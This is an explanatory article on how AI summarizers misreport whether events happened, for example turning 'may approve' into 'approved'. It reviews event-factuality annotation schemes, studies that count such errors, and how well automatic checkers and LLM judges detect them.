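# How AI summaries turn planned or conditional actions into completed ones

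## What changes when a summary reports a plan as a fact

Older summarization programs mostly copied sentences from the original text. Language models usually write new ones, which is called abstractive summarization. An abstractive summary can get every person, object and date right and still be wrong about whether something happened. For example, "The board may approve the merger" can become "the board approved the merger", and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that the approval was just a possibility.

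Event status is how a text presents an event: done, under way, planned, conditional, possible or not done. A modality flip is a summary's change of an event's status, above all from planned, conditional or possible to done. Suppose the committee of a village hall keeps these (invented) minutes:

> The hall will close for repairs on 3 June. Volunteers were repainting the kitchen. The builder may start on the roof if the insurer agrees. The secretary cancelled the order for forty chairs, and the supplier has not sent them. A leak possibly caused the damp in the store room. Ms Okafor proposed replacing the boiler.

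A program then produces this summary:

> The hall closed for repairs on 3 June. Volunteers repainted the kitchen, the builder started on the roof and the supplier sent forty chairs. A leak caused the damp in the store room. Ms Okafor replaced the boiler.

The people and things in the summary are all correct, but every sentence is wrong about whether its event has happened. A member who missed the meeting would think the chairs were already there and go looking for them.

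The summary's error about the hall is one of tense, the grammatical marking of when something happens. The minutes put the closure in the future ("will close"), but the summary reports it as having already happened. The form of an English verb is only a loose guide to time, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives the example "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow", where a present form has a future meaning. In another of its examples, "John promised to pay ten pounds", the past tense applies only to the promise, so John may or may not have paid.

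The error in the kitchen example is one of aspect, which marks an event as under way ("was building") or complete ("built"). Both versions are in the past tense, so a check on tense alone would miss the error. For some verbs the change is harmless, because anyone who was pushing a cart has pushed a cart. But someone who was building a house may never have built one, and the kitchen example has the same problem.

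Modality is the marking of possibility, necessity, permission or intention, by words such as "may", "must" and "plans to". The minutes give the builder conditional permission to start on the roof, but the summary reports that the work has started. One modal word can have several meanings. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* illustrates this with "have to", which can express an inference ("It has to be raining", on seeing wet umbrellas), a hospital's rule about when visitors leave, or the need to sneeze. "May" can likewise express permission or possibility. A cautious summary that read "the builder will possibly start on the roof" would therefore also be wrong, because the committee was granting permission, not predicting what the builder would do.

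Negation marks something as not so or not done, and the summary has dropped the "not" from the sentence about the chairs. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "suggests". Without its hedge, the committee's guess about the leak becomes a finding. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups hedges with verbs that leave the truth open, such as "appear", and with phrases like "according to", because all of these indicate how firmly to hold a claim.

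The boiler case is different because the minutes contain no small word that the summary could drop. The main verb itself shows that the replacement was proposed, not made. Entailment is the relation in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another, and it often runs in only one direction. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015), a paper on machine translation, points out that nobody succeeds without having tried. But people often try without succeeding, so "tried to restart the pump" does not entail "restarted the pump".

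Entailment is also the usual test of faithfulness, which is a summary's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is true. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) observes that research on abstractive summaries usually counts a summary as unfaithful when the source does not entail it. All six events in the committee's summary fail that test.

### How shortening loses the status

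The village hall summary is about a third shorter than the minutes, and much of the missing text showed whether anything had happened. The simplest example of how this occurs is sentence compression, an older technique that shortens a sentence by deleting parts of it, because the program adds no words of its own.

*Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (Desai, Xu and Durrett, 2020) describes a system whose rules propose parts of a sentence for deletion, including adverbs, adjectival and prepositional phrases, parentheses and relative clauses. In standard annotation, the grammatical tag for relative clauses, SBAR, also covers clauses that open with "if" or "unless". A program that applied those rules to the minutes could therefore delete "possibly" and "if the insurer agrees". The second sentence would then read "The builder may start on the roof", which is grammatical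 but reports a different decision. The program could also delete "subject to audit" after "approved the accounts" and leave a grammatical sentence.

Desai and colleagues recognized that a sentence can stay grammatical after a deletion but lose important facts. In their example, cutting "of dozens of California wineries" from a sentence about misleading actions leaves it readable but removes the information about whose actions they were. They trained a model to block such deletions, using news headlines paired with the opening sentences of their articles.

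People don't reliably notice when a cut removes the word that marks an event as still to come, at least when nobody asks them to look for it. In *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*, Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019) showed crowdworkers a sentence from web news beside a version with one piece removed, and asked whether the longer could be shortened to the shorter. Workers accepted about 36% of cuts overall, but 78.9% of those that removed time expressions such as "tomorrow". They had been told to accept anything that sounded good, even if the meaning changed, so the figure measures how natural the shortened sentences sounded, not whether workers would have called them accurate. Cuts that sound natural are a problem because they are easy to miss. "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow" still reads smoothly without its last word, which is the only sign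 that the train has yet to leave.

Modal verbs are harder to lose by deletion, because removing "may" from the builder's sentence leaves the ungrammatical "The builder start on the roof". To produce "started", a program has to rewrite the verb, and abstractive summarizers routinely rewrite text. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on assessing faithfulness through question answering, reports that among the abstractive models of that period, factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences shared fewer words with the source.

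Copying whole sentences is safer, but it can still mislead when a neighbouring sentence says that an event is planned or conditional. Suppose the minutes had read, "The builder starts on the roof on Monday. This depends on the insurer." A program that copies only the first sentence turns a conditional event into a settled one without changing a word. Zhang and colleagues had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying text from news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem of reference, connection or misleading selection. In one, a system that copied parts of sentences placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", though the climbers in the article had died trying to reach the summit of Everest. In 10.7% of the summaries, a sentence or fragment was missing the neighbouring text it needed to make sense. The researchers treat such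 summaries as entailed by the source but still liable to mislead, so an entailment test can miss these problems.

A condition can be stated without the word "if". *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for the memory systems of language models, includes essays of eight to twelve sentences in which one sentence describes a habit, another describes the circumstances that trigger it, and a third connects them with a phrase like "it's usually in those moods that". *MemFail* bans "if", "unless", "whenever" and similar words from these essays, and requires at least one unrelated sentence between any two of the three. Instructing a summarizer to preserve every "if" would therefore not protect these conditions.

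Shortening causes only some of these errors, so a summarizer with no length limit would probably still make others. Belem and colleagues asked five language models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, a task that gives little reason to cut anything. Another model judged that between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases, depending on which model wrote them, were more certain or less certain than the original. Differences in length did not fully explain these shifts. Human raters agree only loosely on such comparisons, so the percentages are approximate.

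### Invention, omission and lost attribution

A modality flip is easy to confuse with other faults, such as invented content. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates summaries that distort material from the source from summaries that add material not found there. Flips are distortions, because the event is in the source and only its status has changed. One sentence can contain both faults. One system summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London by saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had "been elected as the new mayor". The system invented the name "Nigel" and reported as finished an election that the article described as still to come.

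Leaving out an event is usually a milder fault than leaving out that it was only planned or conditional. If the summary had omitted the boiler, the absent member would know less but believe nothing false. When a program reports the event but drops a condition such as "if the insurer agrees", readers are misled, because English readers take a bare past-tense sentence as a report of fact.

Loss of attribution is harder to distinguish from reporting a plan as a fact. When "the builder said the roof was done" becomes "the roof was done", the event has the same status in both versions, but the reader no longer knows who vouched for it. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries by language models, has a separate label for opinions that a summary states as fact. In one example, an interviewee's view that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves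 appeared in the summary without attribution. Errors of tense and modality have a different label, and the example given does turn a possibility into a completed action. A judge's ruling that *could* allow students to graduate became a judge who "has allowed" it.

Some verbs show both who made a claim and whether the event has happened. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) creates false claims to train fact-checking models, and one of its methods changes "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". "Forecast" shows that the company expected the growth and that it hadn't happened yet. The rewrite loses both pieces of information, but only the second loss turns a prediction into a completed event.

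### Unfaithful and later true

If the hall does close on 3 June, the sentence "The hall closed for repairs on 3 June" becomes true. It is still unfaithful to the minutes, because they record only a plan.

Maynez and colleagues call correct content that is absent from the source a "factual hallucination", and they are willing to accept it where it improves the summary. One of the systems they tested correctly dated the London election to 2016, though the article never mentions the year. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether to tolerate such additions. The argument for tolerating them is weak for modality flips, because a writer can know the year of a scheduled election in advance, but nobody can yet know whether a plan will succeed. In the mayoral example, the plan failed when Sadiq Khan beat Goldsmith.

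Most halls that announce a closure do close, so someone who checks summaries against later events will miss many cases where a summary reported a planned closure as a completed one. They would catch these errors by comparing the summaries with their sources. The errors that go unnoticed until they cause trouble will tend to involve plans that fell through.

### Flips in other directions

Summaries can also report completed actions as plans. In a chat as printed in *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021), Amanda tells Hannah that she has just texted Larry, but the summary reads "Amanda will text Larry". A repeated text would be harmless, but if "the treasurer has paid the roofer" becomes "the treasurer will pay the roofer", the hall may pay twice.

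AI summaries can also make a claim sound more or less certain than it did in the source. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested were one and a half to two times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. But Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, weakened claims more often than it strengthened them on sentences from radiology reports. A reader therefore cannot correct for the problem by treating every claim in a summary as less certain than it sounds.

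A summary can change a statement's status without reporting a completed event, for example by turning the permission "members may attend the June meeting" into the duty "members must attend the June meeting." Negation makes this error easier. As the machine translation paper notes, not requiring something is close in meaning to permitting its opposite, so "members need not renew by post" leaves them free to renew by post or in some other way. Changing "need" to "must" makes the sentence forbid renewal by post.

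## 2001 to 2012: labelling which events in a text happened

Counting how often a program turns "may start" into "started" requires an agreed set of labels for event status. Researchers developed several such sets well before language models wrote summaries, mostly to help programs extract facts from hospital notes, biology papers and news.

### Words of doubt and denial

A program that searches hospital notes for the word "pneumonia" will list a patient as having the disease even if the note reads "no evidence of pneumonia". NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, dealt with this using a list of phrases such as "denies" and "no evidence of". The program marked a disease or symptom as absent if one of these phrases appeared within a few words of it. This method is easy to run, but it doesn't help with a disease that the doctor only suspects.

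The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a competition in processing hospital records, used finer classes. A medical problem could be present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or someone else's (a mother's breast cancer, for example). A conditional problem occurred only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on climbing stairs. A hypothetical problem was one that might develop later, as in "return if you develop a fever". The classes applied only to medical problems, so a scan that was planned but not yet done got none of these labels.

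Researchers working on biology papers marked hedges directly. In BioScope, a 2008 corpus of clinical notes, scientific abstracts and full papers, annotators marked each word of negation or speculation and its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The biology texts became training data for a 2010 competition, which Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) describe in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. One of their examples is "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The phrase "raises the question" is a hedge, although neither "raises" nor "question" is one by itself. Its scope runs to the end of the sentence, so it makes the cystitis speculative but not the thickening.

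Twenty-three teams took part. The organizers scored them by F-score, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that it finds). On a scale of 0 to 100, the best program scored 86.4 at picking out the uncertain sentences in biology papers. The best score for finding each hedge and its exact scope was only 57.3. Wrongly including a citation in the scope made the whole answer wrong, so this score probably understates how often programs found roughly the right stretch of text.

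The best score on Wikipedia paragraphs was 60.2. The target there was "weasel" wording, such as "some people claim", which gives an opinion without saying whose it is. Words like "legendary" and "clearly" also counted, though they have little to do with whether an event happened. The low score is therefore weak evidence that ordinary hedges are harder to find outside biology.

A hedge detector would catch only some modality flips. The organizers' examples of hedges in biology papers include "may", "suggest", "likely" and "or", but no verbs of planning. A program trained on such examples could flag "A leak possibly caused the damp" in the village hall minutes, but would be unlikely to flag "Ms Okafor proposed replacing the boiler".

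### FactBank

Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank*, label the events instead of the hedges. Their corpus covers 208 news documents with 9,488 events, and builds on TimeBank, a collection in which annotators had already marked events and times. FactBank adds event factuality, the degree to which a text commits a named source to an event's having happened. Each label combines a degree of certainty with a positive or negative sign. The table gives the number of times each combination occurs, as counted by de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*

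| | Positive: it happened or will happen | Negative: it did not or will not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | CT+: 7,749 | CT−: 433 |
| Probable | PR+: 363 | PR−: 56 |
| Possible | PS+: 226 | PS−: 14 |

Another 4,607 labels, about a third of the total, are Uu, or "uncommitted", meaning the source doesn't know whether the event happened or takes no position. The remaining 12 are CTu, for sentences like "John knows whether Mary came", where John is certain but the reader can't tell whether she came.

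*FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) labels events that somebody plans, promises, orders or proposes as uncommitted, because the text could continue with either outcome. If the UN orders Iran to halt its nuclear activities, the next sentence could report that Iran stopped or that it ignored the order. Events in both halves of an "if" sentence are uncommitted too, even when the second half contains "most probably".

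Her procedure can be followed on the sentence "The minister said the firm might not have paid."

1. The annotator finds two events, the saying and the paying.
2. The annotator removes "might" and "not" from the second event, which leaves "The firm paid". The label will describe this positive version, so a minus sign will mean that the payment didn't happen.
3. The annotator lists the sources for each event. The writer of the text is a source for every event, and verbs like "said" add another. The saying has one source, the writer. The paying has two: the writer, and the minister as the writer presents the minister's view.
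4. The annotator chooses a label for each pair of event and source. The writer states outright that the minister spoke, so the saying is CT+. For the minister, the payment is PS−, possibly not made. For the writer it is Uu, because the writer only passes on what the minister said.

Saurí provides tests for the harder choices, based on what a source could add without contradiction. The minister could say "The firm might not have paid, but it probably did", but "The firm probably didn't pay, but it probably did" would sound wrong. The minister's label is therefore "possible" rather than "probable".

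Labelling each source separately helps when checking summaries. If a summary reads "The firm did not pay", the writer's label for the payment changes from Uu to CT−. If it reads "The minister said the firm had not paid", the writer's label stays Uu and only the minister's changes, from PS− to CT−. A program that compared only the writer's labels would miss the second error.

Sources can also contradict one another. Saurí and Pustejovsky's *From structure to interpretation* (2008) discusses a sentence in which the newspaper Izvestiya said the G-7 leaders "pretended" everything was OK in Russia's economy. According to the sentence, the leaders present the economy as certainly fine and Izvestiya holds that it certainly isn't, while the writer takes no side. A summary that said only that Russia's economy was fine would present the leaders' claim as fact.

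FactBank's labels would reveal four of the six errors in the village hall summary. The labels for the roof and the boiler change from uncommitted to certain, the label for the damp from possible to certain, and the label for the chairs from certainly not sent to certainly sent. The other two errors don't change the label. Saurí treats a plain statement about the future as certain, so "the hall will close" and "the hall closed" are both CT+. "Were repainting" and "repainted" are also both CT+. FactBank's scale measures only certainty and negation, so a checker using it would need to record tense and aspect separately.

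Saurí also tells annotators to ignore the surrounding sentences when they label an event. In "The builder starts on the roof on Monday. This depends on the insurer", the first sentence would be labelled CT+ despite the condition in the second.

Annotators could apply the scheme fairly consistently. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (2012), report a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' scores against each other, with 1 as a perfect match, were 0.93 on certain facts and 0.88 on uncommitted events, but only 0.57 on "probable" and 0.56 on "possible". The hedged events that summaries tend to present as more certain are therefore among those on which trained annotators agree least.

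The same article describes De Facto, a program that assigns these labels using hand-written rules and word lists. It got most labels right, but it mislabelled 226 of 804 uncommitted cases (28%) as certain facts. It made the opposite mistake on only 84 of 1,276 certain facts (7%). In a separate run with corrected grammatical analysis, about a third of the errors came from sentence patterns the rules didn't cover, and "if" sentences were among the most common of these.

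### Readers who disagree with the label

Saurí asked annotators to judge only the words on the page, setting aside what they knew about the world and how far they trusted the source. Ordinary readers don't read the news this way. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts wanted to know what readers conclude, so they took 642 events from FactBank and had ten crowdworkers in the United States judge each one. The crowdworkers saw one sentence at a time and decided whether the event did happen or would happen, using FactBank's scale without CTu.

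At least six of the ten readers chose the same label for 500 of the events. FactBank labels 156 of those as uncommitted from the writer's point of view. The readers agreed with that label for only 21 of the 156 and labelled 94 as certain facts.

Most of the difference comes from verbs like "said". In one example, a sentence reporting the resignation of Magna International's chief financial officer ended with "the company said". Under FactBank's rules, the writer is uncommitted about whether the resignation happened, but all ten readers took it as certain. De Marneffe and colleagues checked 78 similar sentences, leaving out those where a word such as "may" modified the event. In 73 of them, most readers agreed either that the event had certainly happened or that it certainly hadn't.

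Readers agreed with FactBank more on conditions. Seven of ten marked the event in "If the heavy outflows continue" as uncommitted, as FactBank did. They could disagree with each other about intentions. When the White House said it would do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions, five readers thought compliance probable and five left it open.

Readers also sometimes judged events differently when the modal verb was the same. All ten readers thought it possible that people who "could become hostages" would do so. But when they read that Iraq "could start hostilities" with Israel, six called the outcome unknown, three called it possible and one called it probable. FactBank labels both events possible, because both sentences contain "could".

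For about a quarter of the 642 events, at least two labels got three or more votes each. Some of this disagreement comes from careless crowdworkers. But de Marneffe and colleagues argue that many of these sentences have no single correct label, and that researchers should keep the full spread of answers instead of the majority choice. The evidence supports them, although a quarter is probably too high for news in general, because they deliberately included every event labelled probable or possible in FactBank's training portion, and such events are harder to label. The crowdworkers might also have agreed more if they had seen whole articles.

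The two projects also measured different things. FactBank records what the writer commits to, while the crowdworkers reported what they believed. A summary can change either one. Suppose a summary of the Magna article says "The chief financial officer resigned" and leaves out "the company said". FactBank's label for the writer would change from uncommitted to fact, but the readers' judgment would stay the same because they already believed the resignation had happened. The summary has lost an attribution, and counting that as a modality flip would make flips look more common than they are.

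When a claim is hedged, the spread of readers' answers can help distinguish a small change of wording from a real error. One sentence in the study said that a company's plans "may have been overly optimistic", and readers split evenly between "possible" and "probable". A summary saying that the plans were "probably" too optimistic would match half the readers, while one saying without a hedge that they were too optimistic would match none. If the only reference label were "possible", both summaries would count as errors, and a checking program would lose marks for accepting the first.

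### Language models and MAVEN-Fact

Later programs learned the labels from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, tested BERT, an early neural language model, on several English datasets of event factuality. BERT scored well on most of them by picking up surface patterns that tend to go with particular labels, but it failed where a reader has to work out the writer's meaning from context.

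FactBank was also small for machine learning, with only 14 labels in the "possibly not" class. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) labelled 112,276 events, the largest collection at the time, in *MAVEN-FACT*. To save money, they had GPT-3.5 screen the training texts for events that were plainly facts. People labelled the remaining training events and the entire test set.

MAVEN-Fact has five labels, because it merges "probable" into "possible". It also treats conditions differently from Saurí's rules. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice "might celebrate" if she wins a medal. They label both the win and the celebration as possible, whereas Saurí's rules would make both uncommitted. Only 323 events in MAVEN-Fact (0.3%) are uncommitted, compared with about a third of the labels in FactBank, so scores on the two collections are not comparable.

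A program that called every event in MAVEN-Fact a certain fact would be right almost 94% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the F-scores for the five labels, giving each equal weight. Such a program would score about 19 out of 100 on this measure. The best system, a version of BERT trained on the task, scored 47.6. GPT-4 scored 42.8 on a sample of the test events, with five examples in its prompt and instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 scored 17.9 at best, slightly worse than calling everything a fact.

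The scores most relevant to summaries are those for events that the text presented as possible, which the averages don't show. The trained system found only 37.5% of these events. GPT-4 found 58.6%, but fewer than half of the events it called possible actually had that label. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores show how well systems did this task in 2024, not how well current ones do.

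Li and colleagues also tested whether giving a model an event's status helps it avoid false statements. They wrote 450 yes-or-no questions, chosen as likely to mislead a model, about events that the documents did not present as facts. GPT-4 answered 83.3% correctly from the document alone, 94.4% with status labels predicted by another trained system, and 97.8% with the correct human labels. Llama 3, a smaller model, improved from 77.6% to 86.2% with the predicted labels and 88.9% with the human ones.

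The gains are large, and automatic labels produced most of them despite being imperfect. But every question was about an event that wasn't a plain fact, so the label was a strong hint. Most events in ordinary text are facts, so there would be fewer errors to prevent, and a wrong label could create new ones.

The questions also have the problem that de Marneffe, Manning and Potts identified. One document includes claims that militants had threatened a bus company for refusing to pay protection money, along with the militants' denial that they bombed its bus. The official answer to the question of whether the bombing happened because the company refused to pay is "No", but a careful reader could reasonably answer that the document leaves it open.

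## Counting tense and modality errors, and catching them automatically

FactBank's annotators labelled events in news written by people. From about 2018, researchers also had to check summaries written by neural networks, which learned the task from thousands of articles or chats paired with short human-written summaries. Researchers estimated that year that about 30% of the networks' summaries contained factual errors, but most early studies recorded only whether a summary was right or wrong. Several teams then drew up lists of error types to find out what was going wrong. The lists differ in how they classify a change of event status, and some have no category for it.

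### Where the error lists put event status

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) starts from Saurí and Pustejovsky's definition of factuality but bases its seven error types on a different theory, in which a sentence describes an event, its participants and its circumstances. Modality is one of the circumstances, along with place, time, manner and direction, so changing "may approve" to "approved" could fall into the same category as naming the wrong city. The list of error types doesn't mention tense.

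Three crowdworkers labelled each sentence of 2,250 news summaries. They found at least one error in 60% of the summaries, and in 92% of those from a collection where each summary is a single sentence. The error categories were too broad to show how many of these were modality errors.

One of the FRANK examples shows how a flip can be labeled as another type of error. The source reports that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that a COVID-19 vaccine is "unlikely to be ready this year". The faulty summary reads "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." Pagnoni and colleagues reasonably label this as an entity error, because the summary names the wrong vaccine, but it also reports as finished something the source calls unlikely.

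The CONFIT paper, by Xiangru Tang and colleagues, sorts errors in summaries of chats into eight categories, including one each for tense, modality and negation. In its examples, a tense error changes "The children will go to the library" to "The children went to the library", and a modality error changes "School may be cancelled today" to "School is cancelled today". The other five categories are missing information, redundant information, wrong circumstances, wrong references to people and wrong objects. The team used these categories to design a training method, which the next section covers.

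They first tried the categories on 19 chats, each summarized by four models. Missing information and wrong references made up about 45% of the errors. They then ran a larger check on 100 chats and 20 meetings. The table shows how many summaries from three standard models of the time contained each type of error.

| Error type | Chats (of 100): BART | Pegasus | T5 | Meetings (of 20): BART | Pegasus | T5 |
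|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Modality | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Negation | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong reference | 37 | 25 | 46 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Tense and modality errors were much rarer than mix-ups about who did what. They look more common in meetings than in chats, but human-written summaries average 322 words for the meetings and 23 for the chats, so meeting summaries have far more room for errors. The annotators also recorded only whether a type of error appeared in a summary, not how often. With 20 meetings, one summary changes a rate by five percentage points, so the differences between models mean little.

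Another weakness of CONFIT's definitions is that they compare a model's summary with the human-written reference summary, which can be wrong. In the chat where Amanda has already texted Larry, the reference says that she "needs to contact Larry", which is no better than the model's "will text". Under the written definition, the correct sentence "Amanda has texted Larry" would count as a tense error. The researchers did mark "will text" as an error of modality and tense, so in this case they evidently went by the chat, which their annotators could see along with the reference.

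Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, criticized CONFIT for relying on references. They checked summaries of 150 chats from the same collection against the chats and found factual errors in about 17% of the human-written summaries and in 36% to 50% of those from each of four models.

Their own list dropped tense and modality. The nearest category is negation, which they define as drawing a wrong conclusion from "contradictory or unconfirmed events". A tentative plan that a summary reports as settled would probably be counted there, along with sentences that only lost a "not". The two studies' counts of negation errors are therefore not directly comparable.

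### TofuEval

By 2024, general-purpose language models had replaced most of these specialized summarizers. For the benchmark TofuEval, Liyan Tang and colleagues (a different team from CONFIT's) had five models summarize 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings. Each model summarized each one three times, focusing on a different topic each time. After removing 23 outputs that weren't summaries, the team had 1,479 summaries containing 3,966 sentences.

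Professional linguistic annotators judged each sentence and explained in writing any errors they found. Linguists on the research team then sorted the errors into types, mostly using those explanations. One type covers tense, aspect and modality together. In a final trial, the linguists agreed on types with a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.39 for FRANK's crowdworkers on sentences that all three judged wrong.

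GPT-3.5, the best of the five summarizers, made at least one factual error in 24% of its interview summaries and about 15% of its meeting summaries. The other four models' rates ranged from 37% to 51%. Tang and colleagues chart the share of each error type but don't say in the text what share were tense and modality errors.

That share would still miss some flips. In one interview, a travel expert predicts what a government report on airlines will show. He starts with "I think what we're going to see" and predicts improvement but "a long way to go". One summary states that the report "will show" that airlines haven't kept their promises. The annotators correctly labelled this as an opinion stated as fact, but it is also a forecast stated without its original uncertainty.

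In the example of the judge whose ruling "could allow" students to graduate, the full summary sentence is "A judge has allowed thousands of students who did not pass to potentially graduate." The hedge "potentially" now applies to the graduating instead of the allowing, so a program that only checked whether the summary had kept some word of uncertainty would miss the error.

### How automatic checkers work

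People can't check every summary, so researchers use programs. The oldest method counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE is the usual measure of this kind. In a simple version, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 1.

If the reference is CONFIT's sentence "The children will go to the library", the wrong summary "The children went to the library" shares five words with it. The two sentences have 13 words in all, and the score is twice the number of shared words divided by that total, which is 10/13, or 0.77. The paraphrase "The kids are going to visit the library" shares only four words with the reference, so it scores lower, at 8/15, or 0.53, even though it is correct.

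A flip hardly changes the score of a longer summary. If a 50-word summary matches its reference except that "may" has become "must", 49 of the 50 words match and the score is 0.98. Later clinical research found that similarity scores also fail to detect when a summary drops uncertainty.

Entailment checkers estimate whether a passage from the source entails a sentence from the summary. In principle this should catch modality flips, but in practice it depends on the checker's training examples. FactCC, an early checker of this type, was trained on news sentences into which its developers had inserted four kinds of mistake. A checker trained like this can be good at finding swapped names but poor at detecting a changed verb.

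Question-answering checkers write questions based on the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. Suppose the village hall summary reads "The builder started on the roof". If the checker asks "What did the builder start on?", it will probably get "the roof" from both texts, even though the minutes only record permission to start. It would need to ask "Has the builder started?" to find the error. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that these checkers ask mostly about people and things because of how they were trained.

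They tested all three kinds of checker against human judgments, adjusting for differences between the summarizers and between the news collections. FactCC had a correlation of 0.20 with the human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.13 for one version of ROUGE, and 0.06 and 0.00 for two question-answering checkers. On the group of errors that includes modality, FactCC did best and that version of ROUGE had a negative correlation. FactCC's result fits the idea that entailment is the better test, although the group also contains wrong names, dates and places.

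The newest method, called an "LLM judge", is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports the summary. TofuEval asked the model whether each sentence was "stated or implied" by the document, with a yes or no answer. Asking about one sentence at a time worked better than asking about a whole summary. On the main topics of the council meetings, GPT-4 scored 74.7% when its verdicts on individual sentences were combined, but only 56.6% when it judged whole summaries. These figures are balanced accuracy, which averages how often the checker accepts correct text and how often it rejects faulty text, so guessing would score 50%.

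### How a good overall score can hide missed flips

When GPT-4 checked interview summaries on main topics in TofuEval, it wrongly rejected only 1.4% of the correct sentences but accepted 68.8% of the faulty ones. AlignScore, a smaller program built for checking facts, accepted 37.9% of the faulty sentences but wrongly rejected 23.9% of the correct ones.

Which of them is better depends on the measure. On average, 17.5% of the sentences in those summaries were faulty, so a batch of 1,000 would contain 175 faulty sentences and 825 correct ones. At the rates above, the two checkers would do roughly this:

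| | GPT-4 | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences found, of 175 | 55 | 109 |
| False alarms, of 825 | 12 | 197 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 87% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 69% |

GPT-4 gets 87% of its verdicts right, only slightly more than the 82.5% a program would get by accepting every sentence. AlignScore finds twice as many errors as GPT-4, but nearly two out of three of its warnings are false.

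Liyan Tang and colleagues also measured how many errors of each type the checkers found. All the checkers did fairly well at finding information that wasn't in the source, perhaps because an unfamiliar name or event stands out, though GPT-3.5 found only about half of these errors. For every other type, including tense and modality, the specialized checkers found a larger share of the errors than the language models did. These results are for 2023 models with simple prompts, and the researchers thought better prompts might help.

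Balanced accuracy is fairer than counting right verdicts, but it can still hide a failure on one type of error. Suppose that a checker reads 1,000 summary sentences, with these (invented) results:

| Type of sentence | Number | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 900 | 870 |
| Wrong names, numbers or invented content | 80 | 72 |
| Modality flips | 20 | 4 |

The checker is right about 946 of the 1,000 sentences, or 94.6%. It accepts 96.7% of the faithful sentences and rejects 76% of the faulty ones, so its balanced accuracy is 86.3%. But it misses 16 of the 20 flips, and a developer watching either figure would have little reason to investigate because both look good. If it had missed all 20, its accuracy would have fallen only to 94.2% and its balanced accuracy to 84.3%.

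Flips are a small share of the errors CONFIT counted, so real benchmarks are likely to have this problem too. The remedy is to report a separate detection rate for flips and include enough of them to make that rate reliable. With only 20 flips, each one changes the rate by five percentage points.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges are sometimes stricter than people. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares the passages that people and models marked as errors. In one comparison, the first annotator marked 176 errors and GPT-4o marked 258. In the other, the annotator marked 144 and GPT-4o marked 298. Telling the models to be more lenient, and showing them an example of correct marking, made them mark even more.

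The people didn't agree closely with each other either. Under the more generous way of matching passages, the two people scored 0.34 in the first comparison, where 1 is perfect agreement, and GPT-4o scored 0.19 against the first person. In the second comparison, the scores were 0.28 and 0.27 respectively. GPT-4o was therefore not always much worse than a second person, but human marks are an unreliable standard for finding the exact words that are wrong.

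*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on specific types of error. Llama 3.3 summarized conversations between people and AI assistants, and trained annotators checked 192 of the summaries for ten types of error. None of the ten covers tense or modality alone, but two come close.

The first is "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary reports what a speaker said as though it were true. This includes actions that speakers say they did, are doing or will do. In one example, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that it "began looking up a recipe". Ramnath and colleagues count this as an error because the summarizer can't know whether the assistant did. They found such errors in 20.8% of the summaries.

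Many of the sentences counted in that figure have only lost an attribution, so it is not a rate of modality flips. The researchers call the category subjective, and acceptable when little is at stake. It matters more in customer service records, for example, where "the agent said she would refund the fee" and "the agent refunded the fee" could lead to different decisions.

The other category is "changed meaning", which covers exaggeration, questions that become statements, and other rewording that alters what a speaker meant. It would include a lost "might", but also a recipe for mushrooms that becomes a recipe for tofu.

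The judges saw a definition and examples of one error type at a time. These are their balanced accuracies for whole summaries:

| Judge | Viewpoint distortion | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.4% | 47.8% |

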